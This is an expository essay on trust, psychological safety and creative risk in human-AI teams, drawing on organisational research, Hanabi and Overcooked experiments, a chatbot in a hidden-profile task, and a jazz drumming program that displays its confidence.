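# Trust and risk-taking in human-AI teams, and why opaque machine partners are hard to work with

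## Trust, psychological safety and creative risk in teams

Researchers who study teamwork define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions without being able to control them. Psychologists and management scholars have studied trust among people since at least the 1950s, mainly because people who work together often depend on each other. AI systems now work alongside people in hospitals, offices, video games and music, and researchers have begun to ask whether trust forms in the same way when one member of the team is a machine. Much of the difficulty in trusting a machine is that people usually cannot see how it decides what to do.

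A saxophonist and a pianist are playing a jazz tune over chords they agreed on beforehand when the saxophonist thinks of a phrase in a distant key. It could sound wonderful if the pianist moves with her. If the pianist keeps to the agreed chords, the phrase will clash with them, and the audience will think the saxophonist has lost her place. Staying with the chords is the safe option, so playing the phrase is a *creative risk*: a departure from the safe option in joint creative work that may fail in front of the others or because they do not follow.

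What she does next depends partly on whether she believes he is able, means well and keeps to acceptable principles. These beliefs make up his *perceived trustworthiness*. She may have heard him follow stranger turns than this one, or she may doubt that he can react quickly enough. She may think he would be glad to help her, or suspect that he would rather make her look bad. She will also know whether he observes bandstand etiquette, such as leaving room for another player's solo. Trust depends on these beliefs but is distinct from them. It is her willingness to go ahead with the phrase and rely on his response.

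In a bigger band, the musician would also have a sense of whether people laugh at mistakes or let them pass. *Psychological safety* is a belief shared in a team that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as voicing an unfinished idea. Before she takes a risk in her playing, she will probably look at the pianist. If the pianist nods, that is an *internal-state signal*, a cue that shows a partner's current confidence or intention. If the pianist were behind a curtain, she would have to play without that cue. This would be a mild case of *opacity*, which is when people cannot see the reasons, confidence or plans of a partner they work with.

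### How trust leads to risk, and how it can fail to start

The standard account of these steps comes from organisational research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) proposed it in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* for two people at work, one of whom has to decide whether to trust the other. They argued that earlier writers had confused trust with its causes and results, so their model separates the three and puts them in order.

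Trust in another person depends partly on beliefs about their ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so trust based on it may not extend to other tasks. A manager may trust a gifted analyst with the figures and still not let her call an important customer. Benevolence is the belief that the other person wants to do one good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is the belief that they keep to principles one finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough, since most people would not credit someone with integrity for consistently pursuing profit at any cost. Trust also depends on the person doing the trusting. Some people trust readily and others hardly at all, and this propensity matters most before there is any evidence about the particular partner.

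Trust then leads to what Mayer and colleagues called risk taking in relationship, such as handing over the account, admitting the mistake or playing the phrase. Trust is a willingness to take a risk, and a person is exposed to loss only when she acts on it. She acts if her trust in the partner is greater than the risk she perceives in the situation. Apart from her view of the partner, that perceived risk reflects what she stands to gain or lose and how familiar the situation is. So the same saxophonist may take a chance on a quiet Tuesday and play safe at a televised concert, though her opinion of the pianist has not changed.

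In the model, the outcome changes her beliefs about the pianist, and those beliefs raise or lower her trust the next time. If he follows her and the passage works, she thinks better of his ear or his goodwill, depending on which she credits. If he doesn't follow, she thinks worse of one or the other. After enough rounds, her trust should become *calibrated*, meaning high where he is reliable and low where he is not.

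Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from predictability with the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Employees can predict exactly how he will react, so they keep bad news to themselves. Similarly, a saxophonist who knows that the pianist never strays from the chart will not stray either. People can also cooperate without trust. Two colleagues may work well together only because a powerful manager would punish either of them for doing harm, so neither is really at risk from the other.

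Suppose the saxophonist's trust, T, starts slightly below the risk she sees, R. She plays safe, and the pianist plays the agreed chords, as he would have done whatever his character. She learns nothing about how he would have responded if she had taken a risk, so T is still below R at the next concert and the one after that. Two players who would have supported each other in any risk can go on like this for years, each believing the other is a cautious musician.

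Mayer and colleagues saw the problem but left it for later research. They wrote that an employee who has had few dealings with a manager may have to be vulnerable first to see how the manager handles it, which takes something close to blind faith. Some of the beliefs are easier to form in advance than others. The saxophonist can judge the pianist's ability from his recordings and ask other musicians whether he keeps his word, but his goodwill towards her in particular is harder to learn about from a distance. Mayer and colleagues therefore expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship and benevolence to matter more as the two people deal with each other directly.

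The model also suggests some solutions. A person with a high propensity to trust will start above the threshold. Lowering the stakes lowers the threshold itself, which is presumably one reason why bands rehearse. Checking up on the partner is a third option, but it can backfire. Drawing on older studies of supervision, Mayer and colleagues described a cycle in which a supervisor who trusts little watches an employee closely, the employee takes this as a sign of distrust and may retaliate when he can, and the supervisor, expecting this, keeps watching. And when rules leave a person no choice, good behaviour reveals little about whether he would have behaved well without them.

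### Psychological safety as a belief about the group

The discussion so far concerns one person's trust in another. But someone who offers a half-formed idea in a meeting faces the whole team, which has habits that can't be traced to any one member. Amy Edmondson of Harvard University studied these habits. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) began by observing that teams learn when members ask for help, admit errors, seek feedback and try things out, and that each of these acts can make the person look incompetent. In earlier work on hospital teams, she had found that nurses in some units reported medication errors freely, while nurses in other units of the same hospital kept quiet about them.

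Her 1999 study looked at teams in an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She watched eight team meetings and interviewed 17 people, then used what she heard to write a questionnaire, which 427 members of 51 teams filled in. Most of the teams were ordinary departmental ones, and the rest were self-managed production and sales teams, product development groups and project groups. Two or three managers outside each team, who received its work, separately rated how the team learned and how well it performed. Afterwards she returned to seven teams that had scored very high or very low on learning, to see how they differed.

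To measure psychological safety, team members rated seven statements from very inaccurate to very accurate. One was "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Another was "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you," and agreeing with it lowered the safety score. Members of the same team tended to give similar answers, and teams differed from one another, as one would expect if safety is a property of the group rather than of individual temperament.

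Teams with more psychological safety reported far more learning, with a correlation of .80 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). That figure is somewhat inflated, because the same people rated both in one questionnaire and members of a cheerful team tend to give high ratings throughout. When Edmondson used outside managers' ratings of learning instead, the correlation fell to .60, which is still high for a study of this kind. The people who received the teams' work also gave higher performance ratings to teams that learned more. Safety seemed to help performance through learning, since it had no clear effect of its own once she took learning into account.

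She also tested a rival explanation, that teams speak up when members are confident the team can do its job. This confidence was associated with learning when considered alone. When she included psychological safety in the same analysis, confidence explained almost none of the learning that members reported, though it kept a modest effect on the learning that outsiders observed. The finding is slightly at odds with the model of Mayer and colleagues, in which believing in another's ability raises trust. The two are compatible only if trust is always trust to do something in particular. Confidence that colleagues can solve a problem is a poor guide to how they will treat someone who asks a basic question about it or admits to causing it.

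The follow-up visits illustrate the numbers. In a production team that stained furniture parts, one member recalled that people used to respond to a complaint about drips by looking for faults in the complainer's own work. Now they said thank you and fixed the drips. By contrast, a member of a team that prepared brochures for dealers said that the leader did not want to hear when things went badly, and members coped by keeping to themselves or planning to leave. Two product development teams from the first round of visits did work that was closer to creative work. One quickly tried many designs in parallel, and its members spoke of trusting each other to make the right decisions. Members of the other worried that management would reprimand them. They developed one solution at a time in great detail, showed it to customers late, and repeatedly had to abandon it.

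Edmondson thought that low-learning teams like the brochure team were likely to stay stuck unless someone stepped in, because members who feel unsafe hide the concerns the team needs to discuss. This is the stalled loop again, in a group. Either nobody speaks up, so nobody finds out that it would have been all right, or one person does and gets the reaction everybody feared.

Trust is a stance towards one member of a team, whereas psychological safety is a belief about how the group as a whole will respond. A saxophonist may trust the drummer completely and still say nothing at rehearsal because of what the rest of the band is like. Edmondson held that safety grows out of mutual trust and respect and goes beyond both, but she conceded that the two partly overlapped in her data and that her questionnaire could not conclusively separate safety from trust. She distinguished safety more firmly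 from *team cohesion*, which is how strongly the members of a team feel bound to one another. Close-knit groups sometimes find it harder to disagree, so their members may still avoid taking risks.

Her survey covered one company at one point in time, so it could not establish whether safety or risk-taking came first. She suspected, but could not test, both that safety encourages people to take risks and that unpunished risks make the team feel safer. She also argued that beliefs of this kind build up over months of shared history and cannot form meaningfully in a laboratory. Researchers who put strangers together for an hour, as in many experiments with machines, have to answer that objection.

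### What the pooled studies of human teams add

*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) is the most direct test of the Mayer model. It is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate, and it covers 132 independent samples of working adults. Thirteen of these samples, with 1,384 people in total, measured both trust and risk-taking. The average correlation between the two was .34, or .42 after correcting for measurement error in the questionnaires. People who trust someone more therefore tend to take more risks with that person, but at .34 trust accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in risk-taking. The rest would include the effect of the stakes, which people in the model weigh against their trust. The correlation also varied between studies by more than chance and measurement error could explain, so it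 probably depends on circumstances that thirteen samples are too few to identify.

Corrected correlations with trust were .67 for beliefs about the other person's ability, .63 for benevolence and .62 for integrity, compared with .27 for the general propensity to trust. When Colquitt and colleagues entered all four together, each still predicted trust, with ability the strongest predictor. Contrary to the sequence in the original model, ability and integrity also predicted risk-taking directly, even among people with equal levels of trust. A person may apparently rely on a colleague because the colleague is good at the job, without feeling any particular trust. That possibility matters for machine partners because many people would more readily credit them with ability than with goodwill.

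In these studies, risk-taking meant delegating an important task, sharing information openly, choosing not to monitor, turning down safeguards, or deferring to the other's judgement. A player who leaves the agreed chords also gives up control and may suffer for it, but what she plays might be bad however well her partner behaves. Applying the figure of .34 to creative risk assumes that it carries over from these workplace risks, which the studies did not check.

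Researchers studying trust across whole teams have mostly looked at performance. De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie, in *Trust and team performance*, combined 112 studies covering 7,763 teams and found that teams whose members trust each other perform better. Morrissette, in *Team trust and team performance*, included only real teams in education and business, not groups assembled by experimenters. Across 84 studies and 5,582 teams, the average correlation was .34, or .40 after correction for measurement error, again with large differences between studies. These correlations would be positive whether trust produced good work, good work produced trust, as the feedback loop of Mayer and colleagues predicts, or both, so they don't establish the direction of cause.

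Research on psychological safety now extends well beyond one furniture company. Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, drew on 136 independent samples with over 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. Edmondson's correlations of .80 and .60 between safety and learning remain useful because the gap between them gives some idea of how much the result depends on who does the rating. Few later researchers seem to have observed teams directly, as she did. According to a summary of *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, whose literature search ended in October 2021, all 217 studies in the review relied on self-reports, and none observed behaviour. People who report that their team is safe may well speak up more, but the evidence for this comes largely from their own reports.

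### Improvisation, group flow and the use of a glance

Risk is audible in musical improvisation, which also moves much faster than office work. At 120 beats a minute, a four-beat bar lasts two seconds. When the saxophonist leaves the chords, the pianist has about one bar to notice, work out where she is going and join her. A duo can go through the whole cycle of belief, risk and outcome several times in a single tune, while a manager and an employee might need three months.

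Scholars of improvisation have long held that trust matters when people improvise together. *In a Silent Way* (McCormack, Gifford and colleagues, 2019), which describes an improvising software drummer the team built, reviews this work. It cites Waterman (2015) on trust in group improvisation, and cites Waterman again, together with Duncan and West (2018), for the wider claim that trust and risk-taking are both part of successful group work. This consensus deserves some weight because it comes from people who know the practice well, but it does not come with an effect size, as the organisational studies do.

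Researchers in the same field have also written a good deal about *flow*, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's name for full absorption in a task. A person in flow has a sense of effortless control and complete focus, loses self-consciousness, and wants to continue the activity for its own sake. Researchers usually measure flow by questionnaire and treat it as a sign of engagement, though they have also looked for signs of it in heart rate, blood pressure and the stress hormone cortisol. In group flow, the members of an ensemble reach this state together. Keith Sawyer, who studies creativity in groups, is among those who consider it an important part of good group improvisation.

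Flow plausibly depends on psychological safety, although the two ideas come from separate fields and the link has not been established. Edmondson thought that safety works by relieving people of too much concern about how others will react. A player with that concern is self-conscious almost by definition, and losing self-consciousness is one of the marks of flow. If the link holds, a band that punishes mistakes will discourage its members from playing risky phrases and also keep them from becoming absorbed in the safe ones.

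Improvisers communicate mostly through the music, but they also watch each other. Sawyer gives these visual cues an important role, describing creativity in a group performance as something that players achieve through ephemeral signs. McCormack and colleagues concluded from this that any signal between improvisers has to be simple and precise, since nobody has time to study it, and has to convey something the music does not. For example, a glance at the end of a phrase can mean that the other player should take over. A player who leans in is probably about to do something, and one with her eyes shut may not want to be interrupted.

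In terms of Mayer and colleagues' model, a glance is unusually valuable because it can show the saxophonist something about how the pianist will respond before she takes a risk. Ordinarily she has to take the risk first, and that requirement stalls the loop. If she looks up and he is already watching her with his hands ready, she learns in half a second that he is attending and willing, though not that he can follow. That may be enough for her to trust him and take the risk on an evening when his record alone would not be. McCormack and colleagues argued that the lack of body language and eye contact makes it harder to build trust with a non-human partner, and therefore harder to take risks, because the human has to infer every intention from the sound.

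### Human-AI teams and the sources of opacity

A *human-AI team* consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems working interdependently towards a shared goal. This definition has proved hard to apply. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) found that researchers use the term both for a person and a face-recognition system that together decide whom to let into a building, and for two people flying a reconnaissance mission with an AI as the third crew member. During their literature search, they excluded 111 papers that used the term but didn't explain how the people and the machine worked together.

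They sorted the remaining 53 experimental papers into five types, using categories from the psychology of human teams. One of these categories, how members depend on each other, is particularly useful here. In pooled work, each member contributes separately and somebody adds up the results. In sequential work, one member must finish before the next can start. Reciprocal work goes back and forth between two members, as in a jazz duo, and in intensive work all the members act on one another at once, as in a quintet. A person who checks a machine's answers one by one is doing sequential work. She takes some risk in accepting an answer, but she has no occasion to offer an unfinished idea and hope that the machine will do something with it. Hughes and Habli doubted whether findings carry over from one type of team to another, and that doubt seems well founded for creative risk.

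A prior question is whether a machine is the kind of thing one can trust. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to a party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. They pointed out that a farmer who plants a crop takes a chance on the rain but does not trust it. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) tried to apply this idea to machines in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, restricting their account to automation to which the user attributes intent. They kept vulnerability as a condition, so the user must see that a bad outcome is possible and must not want it. On that view, whether the musician can trust the drumming program depends on whether she treats it as a partner who might let her down or as something like the rain. Whether the program really intends anything makes little difference.

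If the saxophonist does treat the machine as a partner, she will want to know what it is about to do, but she may be unable to find out, for several different reasons. One is complexity. A large neural network turns input into output through a huge number of small numerical steps, none of which corresponds to a reason a person could read and weigh. Its developers can inspect every number and still be unable to explain why it played a fill in bar nine. Human brains are no easier to read, but the saxophonist has never needed access to the pianist's neurons, because she has had his face, his habits and his own account of what he was trying to do.

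Some opacity is deliberate, in that the information exists but someone has decided not to share it. The developer of a language model may hide its *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text that the model writes before its answer, or may show users only a summary. People also withhold information from one another. A manager at the furniture company complained to Edmondson about colleagues who kept information to themselves, so that it never reached the team. A change of policy could remove this kind of opacity immediately, while research on neural networks will not.

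Even a simple machine with an entirely candid maker would lack bodily cues. An unsure pianist tends to look unsure without meaning to. A program of the kind McCormack and colleagues describe has comparable information, because it calculates a probability for each thing it might play next, and the spread of those probabilities shows how close the choice was. But most of that information is lost when the program selects one option. A saxophonist playing with it hears the same drum stroke whether the program rated that stroke far above every alternative or barely above the next one.

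## What people cannot work out when a partner's decisions are hidden

A saxophonist playing with a human drummer constantly picks up on signs of his reasons. She uses them to predict what he will do next, tell a deliberate surprise from a mistake, decide how far to rely on him in the passage they are playing, and work out what to change when something goes wrong. Each of these is harder with a machine drummer if she can hear its strokes but gets no sign of the reasons for them.

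Prediction matters because partners often have no time to wait and see what the other will do. If a saxophonist knows that the drummer is building towards a climax, she can start a long phrase that peaks when he does. Otherwise she has to extrapolate from what he has played so far. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) draws on joint activity theory, which holds that skilled partners anticipate each other accurately and that they can do so only if they have common ground, meaning shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions.

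Many learned programs have little common ground with people, because they formed their habits in games with copies of themselves. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, give an example from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering dishes. They trained a set of programs this way, a method called self-play, starting each from different random settings. When a program stood below a pot with an onion in its hands, facing left, some of them tended to walk left and others to go up to the pot. Either habit works with a partner who has the same one. A person playing with one of these programs has to choose which way to move to avoid it, and nothing on the screen shows her which habit it has.

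The right response to a partner's surprising move depends on the reason for it. Suppose a pianist plays a chord that doesn't belong. The saxophonist should follow him if he meant it, but carry on as though nothing had happened if his hand slipped. She can usually tell which it was from his face, but if her partner is a program, she has only the chord to judge by.

The best-known example is the program AlphaGo's 37th move in its Go match against the champion Lee Sedol, which people at first took for a mistake and only later understood was pivotal to its win. Had AlphaGo been playing with a teammate, the teammate would have needed to understand the move in time. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, warn that in cooperative games a strong move that looks like a blunder may make the partner lose trust in the machine. They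 suggest either training the machine not to make such moves or explaining them to the partner beforehand.

Siu and colleagues also have some evidence of what people object to. Their 241 participants played Hanabi, a cooperative card game often used to study teamwork with machines. Two players build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited supply of hints, such as pointing out all the red cards in the partner's hand. Siu and colleagues added a button for players to press whenever the machine's last move seemed questionable. Of the presses that came after the machine played a card, 43% concerned a card it already knew was unplayable. Of those that came after a discard, 13% concerned a card it knew was playable. These moves were plain blunders, but the other complaints may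 have concerned subtler mistakes, or good moves whose purpose the player had missed. We can't tell which from the button data, and the players had no sure way to tell either.

Someone who knows how good a partner is on average still has to decide whether to rely on it in a given case. *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in the design of an AI member for a committee that ranked school essays. In pilot sessions with eight students, an early version gave its conclusions without any sign of doubt. Participants found this aggressive and said it sounded like a "reference answer". They wanted the AI to express uncertainty whenever it was unsure, and they asked what it was capable of. The designers then gave it an uncertain tone when the underlying model had low confidence, and prepared answers to questions about its abilities. Knowing the AI's general abilities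 helps a committee decide how much weight to give it overall, but the committee needs the uncertain tone to tell when to doubt its view of a particular essay.

After a failure, a person needs to know what went wrong before deciding what to do next. Suppose the saxophonist moves to a distant key and a piano program stays on the agreed chords. If the program did not detect the change, she should play the new key more plainly next time. If it detected the change but rated following her slightly below staying put, she may only need to try again. If it cannot leave the written chords, she should drop the idea. All three cases sound the same to her, though a human pianist could tell her during the break which one it was. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, the outcome of a risk changes a person's beliefs about the partner, but she has to know which belief to change.

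A diagnosis is also of little use if people cannot correct the partner. In the main study by Zheng and colleagues, 20 English teachers worked in pairs with the essay-ranking AI. A machine-learning model supplied the AI's scores and explanations, while a human operator controlled its part in the discussion under strict rules. The AI's vote counted as much as each teacher's. The teachers valued its input but gave it a secondary role because it could not take their views into account or keep up with the discussion.

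### What a signal is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how a player loses out by not knowing her partner's state. She chooses between a safe move, which gives 0, and a bold move, which gains 4 if the partner follows and loses 6 if it doesn't. If the partner follows with probability *p*, the bold move gives 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6 on average. The bold move is therefore better on average than the safe one only if the partner has a more than 60% chance of following.

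The partner is ready half the time. When it is ready, it has an 80% chance of following a bold move, and otherwise the chance is 20%. A bold move is therefore worth 2 on average when the partner is ready and −4 when it isn't. For a player who can't tell whether the partner is ready, the chance that it follows is 50%, which makes a bold move worth −1 on average. Her best choice is to play safe every time, which earns her 0.

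A light that is on only when the partner is ready would be a truthful internal-state signal. The player would make a bold move when the light is on and a safe one when it is off, earning 2 in half the moments and 0 in the rest, an average of 1, even though the partner is no more skilled than before. If someone reversed the wiring and the player still believed the light, she would be bold only when the partner isn't ready, and her average would fall to −2, which is worse than having no signal. Researchers have measured how truthful and false signals affect people who play with a machine.

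Most real signals are sometimes wrong. If the light is right with probability *q* in either state, a player who follows it earns 3*q* − 2 on average. The light is therefore worth following only if it is right more than two thirds of the time, although a light that is right 60% of the time still carries some information. A player who knows the light is reversed can do as well as one with an accurate light by reading it backwards.

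Without the light, the player never makes a bold move, and she is stuck in the same loop as the two cautious musicians. If she starts by guessing that her partner has a 50% chance of following, this can happen even when the real chance is 80% at every moment and each bold move would earn 2 on average. Opacity can therefore keep people from taking risks even with a capable partner, and they then never see the evidence that would build their trust in it.

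Two people can break the loop if one of them takes a chance and it goes well, but this is harder when the partner's readiness varies. In the example, a player who made a hundred bold moves without the light would lose about 100 points and correctly learn that the partner follows half the time, which confirms that she should stay safe. Her trust would be accurate on average but wouldn't help her pick the right moment. She might find her own cue, such as the partner following more readily after a rest, but only after making many losing moves.

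The example exaggerates how little people learn from playing safe. A saxophonist can learn something about a machine partner's timing from easy material, but less about how it would handle a change of key.

### Learned and rule-based partners in Hanabi

A partner can be good at a task and still be hard to work with. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked 29 adults to play three games of Hanabi with each of two programs. SmartBot followed rules that a programmer had written. Other-Play had learned the game by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. Its designers had trained it to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The researchers varied which program came first and did not tell participants which was which. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and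 to prefer it.

Scores did not differ significantly between the two programs. But when participants compared them directly, they strongly favoured SmartBot on every question except the one about mental workload. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it the better player. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one short of a perfect score, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed. One of them scored a total of 70 over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot. According to MIT Hong Kong Innovation Node's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found Other-Play, the learned partner, unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy even when the team scored well.

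The 19 players who rated themselves as experienced gave Other-Play much lower marks than the 10 novices did, although the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, which they cannot do when a partner plays in an unfamiliar way. They also found that experience correlated significantly with score in SmartBot games but not in Other-Play games. This is only weak evidence for their explanation, because the two correlations were similar (.25 and .19).

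Neither program showed its reasons, so the preference for SmartBot must have come from how the programs played. Programs that practise with copies of themselves tend to develop codes that outsiders cannot read, which researchers call secretive conventions. Other-Play's training is meant to prevent this but does not always succeed. Some versions use a hint about colour to tell the partner to discard her fifth card, but a person who receives that hint will naturally think about the colour. SmartBot, by contrast, uses conventions common among human players.

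Communication from people to the program failed too. After Other-Play had failed to act on several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away," and no longer saw the point of working with it. People who reported a low mental workload with Other-Play had often become frustrated and given up on teamwork. Human Hanabi players commonly agree on conventions before a game and review the game afterwards, which gives them a chance to discover why a hint failed, but participants could do neither with the programs.

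In a later study, from 2025, Siu and colleagues had 241 participants each play with two of eight programs. Programs trained by a method called off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, so people do not reject machine partners simply because their play was learned. In its simplest form, this method produces a program that acts on the facts of the game and does not look for hidden meanings in its partner's moves. If a person tells it that a card is red, it takes the hint to mean only that the card is red. Its neural network is as unreadable as any other, but its moves are easier to interpret.

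SmartBot and Other-Play received comparable teamwork ratings this time. In 2021, the difference between their ratings came mostly from experienced players, so a different mix of players may explain the change. The team's score was again a poor predictor of how people felt about the partner. When a program that moved at random was excluded, the correlation between score and ratings was .20, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

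Siu and colleagues suspected that people react especially badly to obvious blunders. They estimated that each one-percentage-point increase in how often a program discarded a card that its information showed to be playable was associated with a 9-point drop on a 35-point teamwork scale. These rates came from games between programs, in which only the random program, out of eight, made this mistake in more than about half a percent of its moves. The estimate therefore extends beyond the data, and the correlation behind it was no stronger than the one for score.

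The study by Attig and colleagues adds a human partner to the comparison. Its 94 students played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based program called Piers and two with a learned program called Rainbow. They found out whether each partner was human only after playing with it, but before rating it. On a cooperativity scale from 1 to 6, the human partners averaged 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4. For predictability alone, the human partners and Piers both averaged 3.7, and Rainbow averaged 2.3.

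The students probably gave Rainbow low marks partly because it played badly, not only because it was opaque. It had learned the game by playing with Piers, and programs that train with a single partner make more mistakes with anyone else. Opacity and bad play are hard to separate in much of the research, because learned programs that people cannot understand often cannot interpret people's actions either.

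Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play Overcooked with six programs that had learned the game, in random order. One program had trained with varied partners in varied kitchens and had also practised predicting what would happen next, which depends partly on what the partner does. It scored highest with people, who also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others, although it did not show them its reasons or plans.

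A machine that can predict what a person will do can apparently make up for some of her difficulty in predicting the machine. This works well in a kitchen, where the program can detect that she has picked up an onion and do something else. Creative risk is harder because she has to act before the machine has anything to adapt to, and she will hold back if she doubts that it will adapt.

### A chatbot with undisclosed knowledge

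Unlike Hanabi players, people who consult a chatbot at work often don't know what information their partner has. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) studied such a situation in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* using a hidden-profile task, in which each team member holds different facts and the team has to pool them to find the best option.

The 215 participants, all students, formed 81 teams. Each team acted as an airline committee choosing a pilot from four candidates, with ten facts about each. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. Everyone received the other candidates' good points and Gamma's bad ones, but most of Gamma's good points were split among individual members. Most people could therefore be expected to favour the wrong candidate at first.

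Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and Alex, a chatbot that ran on the language model GPT-3.5 and held all 40 facts. In the remaining teams, Alex replaced the third person and held only that person's 24 facts, eight of which nobody else had. The researchers told participants that Alex had information relevant to the decision but did not say how much.

| | People only | Alex with all the facts | Alex with some of the facts |
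|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Trust in Alex (1 to 5) | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |
| Accepted Alex's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |

Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, so only the teams with a fully informed Alex did much better than chance. The partly informed Alex recommended a wrong candidate, as anyone with its facts probably would have, and the teams that rejected its advice were right to do so. But the individual facts it gave were accurate and necessary, and the teams didn't benefit from those either. Even when Alex had listed everything it knew, only about 23% of these teams chose Gamma. All eight teams that got the answer right included someone who had favoured Gamma before the discussion began.

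These teams discussed Alex's unique facts more intensely than teams in the other groups discussed the same facts, and they questioned its answers more than twice as often as teams with the fully informed version did. Zercher and colleagues think they distrusted Alex because nobody could confirm what it alone knew. When Alex held all the facts, someone in the team could always vouch for each one. The participants also knew that every human member held some unique information, but they had no such guidance about Alex, so they had more reason to expect unfamiliar facts from one another than from it.

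A team that knew Alex had seen only part of the file could have set aside its recommendation and still used its facts. Without knowing this, a team that doubts the recommendation has reason to doubt the facts too. More discussion did not solve this problem of deciding how far to rely on a partner in a particular case.

The experiment does not show how much harm came from hiding what information Alex had, because the researchers hid it from both groups that worked with Alex. The group with the fully informed version did well anyway. Measuring the effect would require comparing both groups with teams that knew what information Alex had. The teams with the partly informed version also had two people instead of three, and GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. The results suggest that not knowing the limits of a partner's information does little harm when its advice is right, and much more when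 its facts are right but its advice is wrong.

### Human partners are hidden too

Human partners' decision-making is also hidden. People misread their colleagues and often give mistaken accounts of their own motives. Since every human team has managed with this opacity, it may seem unfair to complain about it in machines.

Online Hanabi tests this objection well because the players cannot see each other's faces or hear each other's voices. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that pairs of people on one website average 17 points out of 25, compared with 15 for the best rule-based programs at that time when paired with people. Students in a study by Attig and colleagues rated the predictability of human partners at only 3.7 out of 6, just above the midpoint and the same as Piers, a program whose rules came from human play.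 People playing online are apparently quite hard to predict, and a program that plays like a person need not be any harder.

Machines can also fail to interpret each other's decisions, even when they have the same kind of design and training. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that learned programs from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together. Such programs can do very well with copies of themselves, but each of these had developed its own conventions.

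So the objection is right that people don't need to see a partner's decision process, and they may come to trust a machine from its record alone. But they need some basis for inferring its intentions, and human partners usually provide a lot. People have similar bodies, so a pianist who hears a long saxophone phrase knows that the player will soon have to breathe. Musicians have often studied the same recordings, so a few notes of a familiar solo can suggest where someone is heading. They also know the conventions of playing together. The Hanabi experiments support the point about conventions, but the point about bodies rests on everyday experience.

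Psychologists call this kind of understanding a *shared mental model*. Team members who have one share a picture of the task, their roles and how each of them is likely to behave, so they can coordinate without explaining every move. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers on people working with autonomous programs or robots. They found that researchers had concentrated on how teams divide roles and develop shared mental models, and had paid much less attention to how teams first form and how they improve over the long term.

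Shared models take time to build, and a very capable machine may leave people little reason to build one. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes Overcooked experiments in which pairs of people improved from game to game as they worked out a common strategy. When people played with a learned program, the team's score stayed level because the program could do most of the task on its own. The people were probably still learning, but the score did not reflect it. Someone who only watches such a program succeed may know very little about how it would respond if she tried something unusual.

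What people learn about one human partner helps them with the next, because human partners often have a lot in common, as most pianists who play the same music do. This is less certain with machines. In the kitchen that Zhang and colleagues describe, a player who has learned to step aside when one program picks up an onion might have to learn the opposite for another program produced by the same training.

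## Showing the machine's confidence and plans during the work

If people can't work out a machine's intentions from its behaviour, its designers can add a display that shows some of those intentions. In live music, the display has to make sense at a glance.

McCormack and colleagues were concerned that musicians would find it hard to trust a partner they couldn't read, and to take risks with it. They built a software drummer with a cartoon face that shows how confident it is about what to play next, to find out whether such a display would help.

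### How the drummer predicts and shows its confidence

The artificial drummer runs on a neural network that learned from three hours of improvised duets. Two human drummers each played with two wind players, on saxophone or clarinet, in swing, funk and rock styles. In some exercises the drummer accompanied a melody, and in others the two players took turns every two or four measures. They all played to a click at 120 beats a minute.

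Software then divided each four-beat measure into 48 equal steps and recorded each step as a token, a code from a fixed vocabulary. One token might stand for a soft snare hit, another for a loud snare hit with a cymbal, and another for silence. The researchers replaced the rarest tokens with silence, which left 451 different tokens.

During a performance, the network takes in the last three measures and generates the next one. It assigns a probability to every token at each of the 48 steps, and the program then picks a token at random, weighted by those probabilities. The program can prepare a measure in five milliseconds, and a drum synthesiser plays the result. On music that was not in its training data, the network predicted each step about as well as a guess among seven equally likely tokens.

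The same probabilities indicate how confident the network is. Suppose there were only four tokens. If the network gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, the next stroke is almost certain, but if it gives each 25%, all four are equally likely. A standard measure of this spread is entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is lower when the network is more confident. It is about 0.24 bits in the first case and 2 bits in the second. McCormack and colleagues mention entropy as a way to assess networks of this kind, and they describe the number behind the face as an index of confidence calculated from the network's probabilities.

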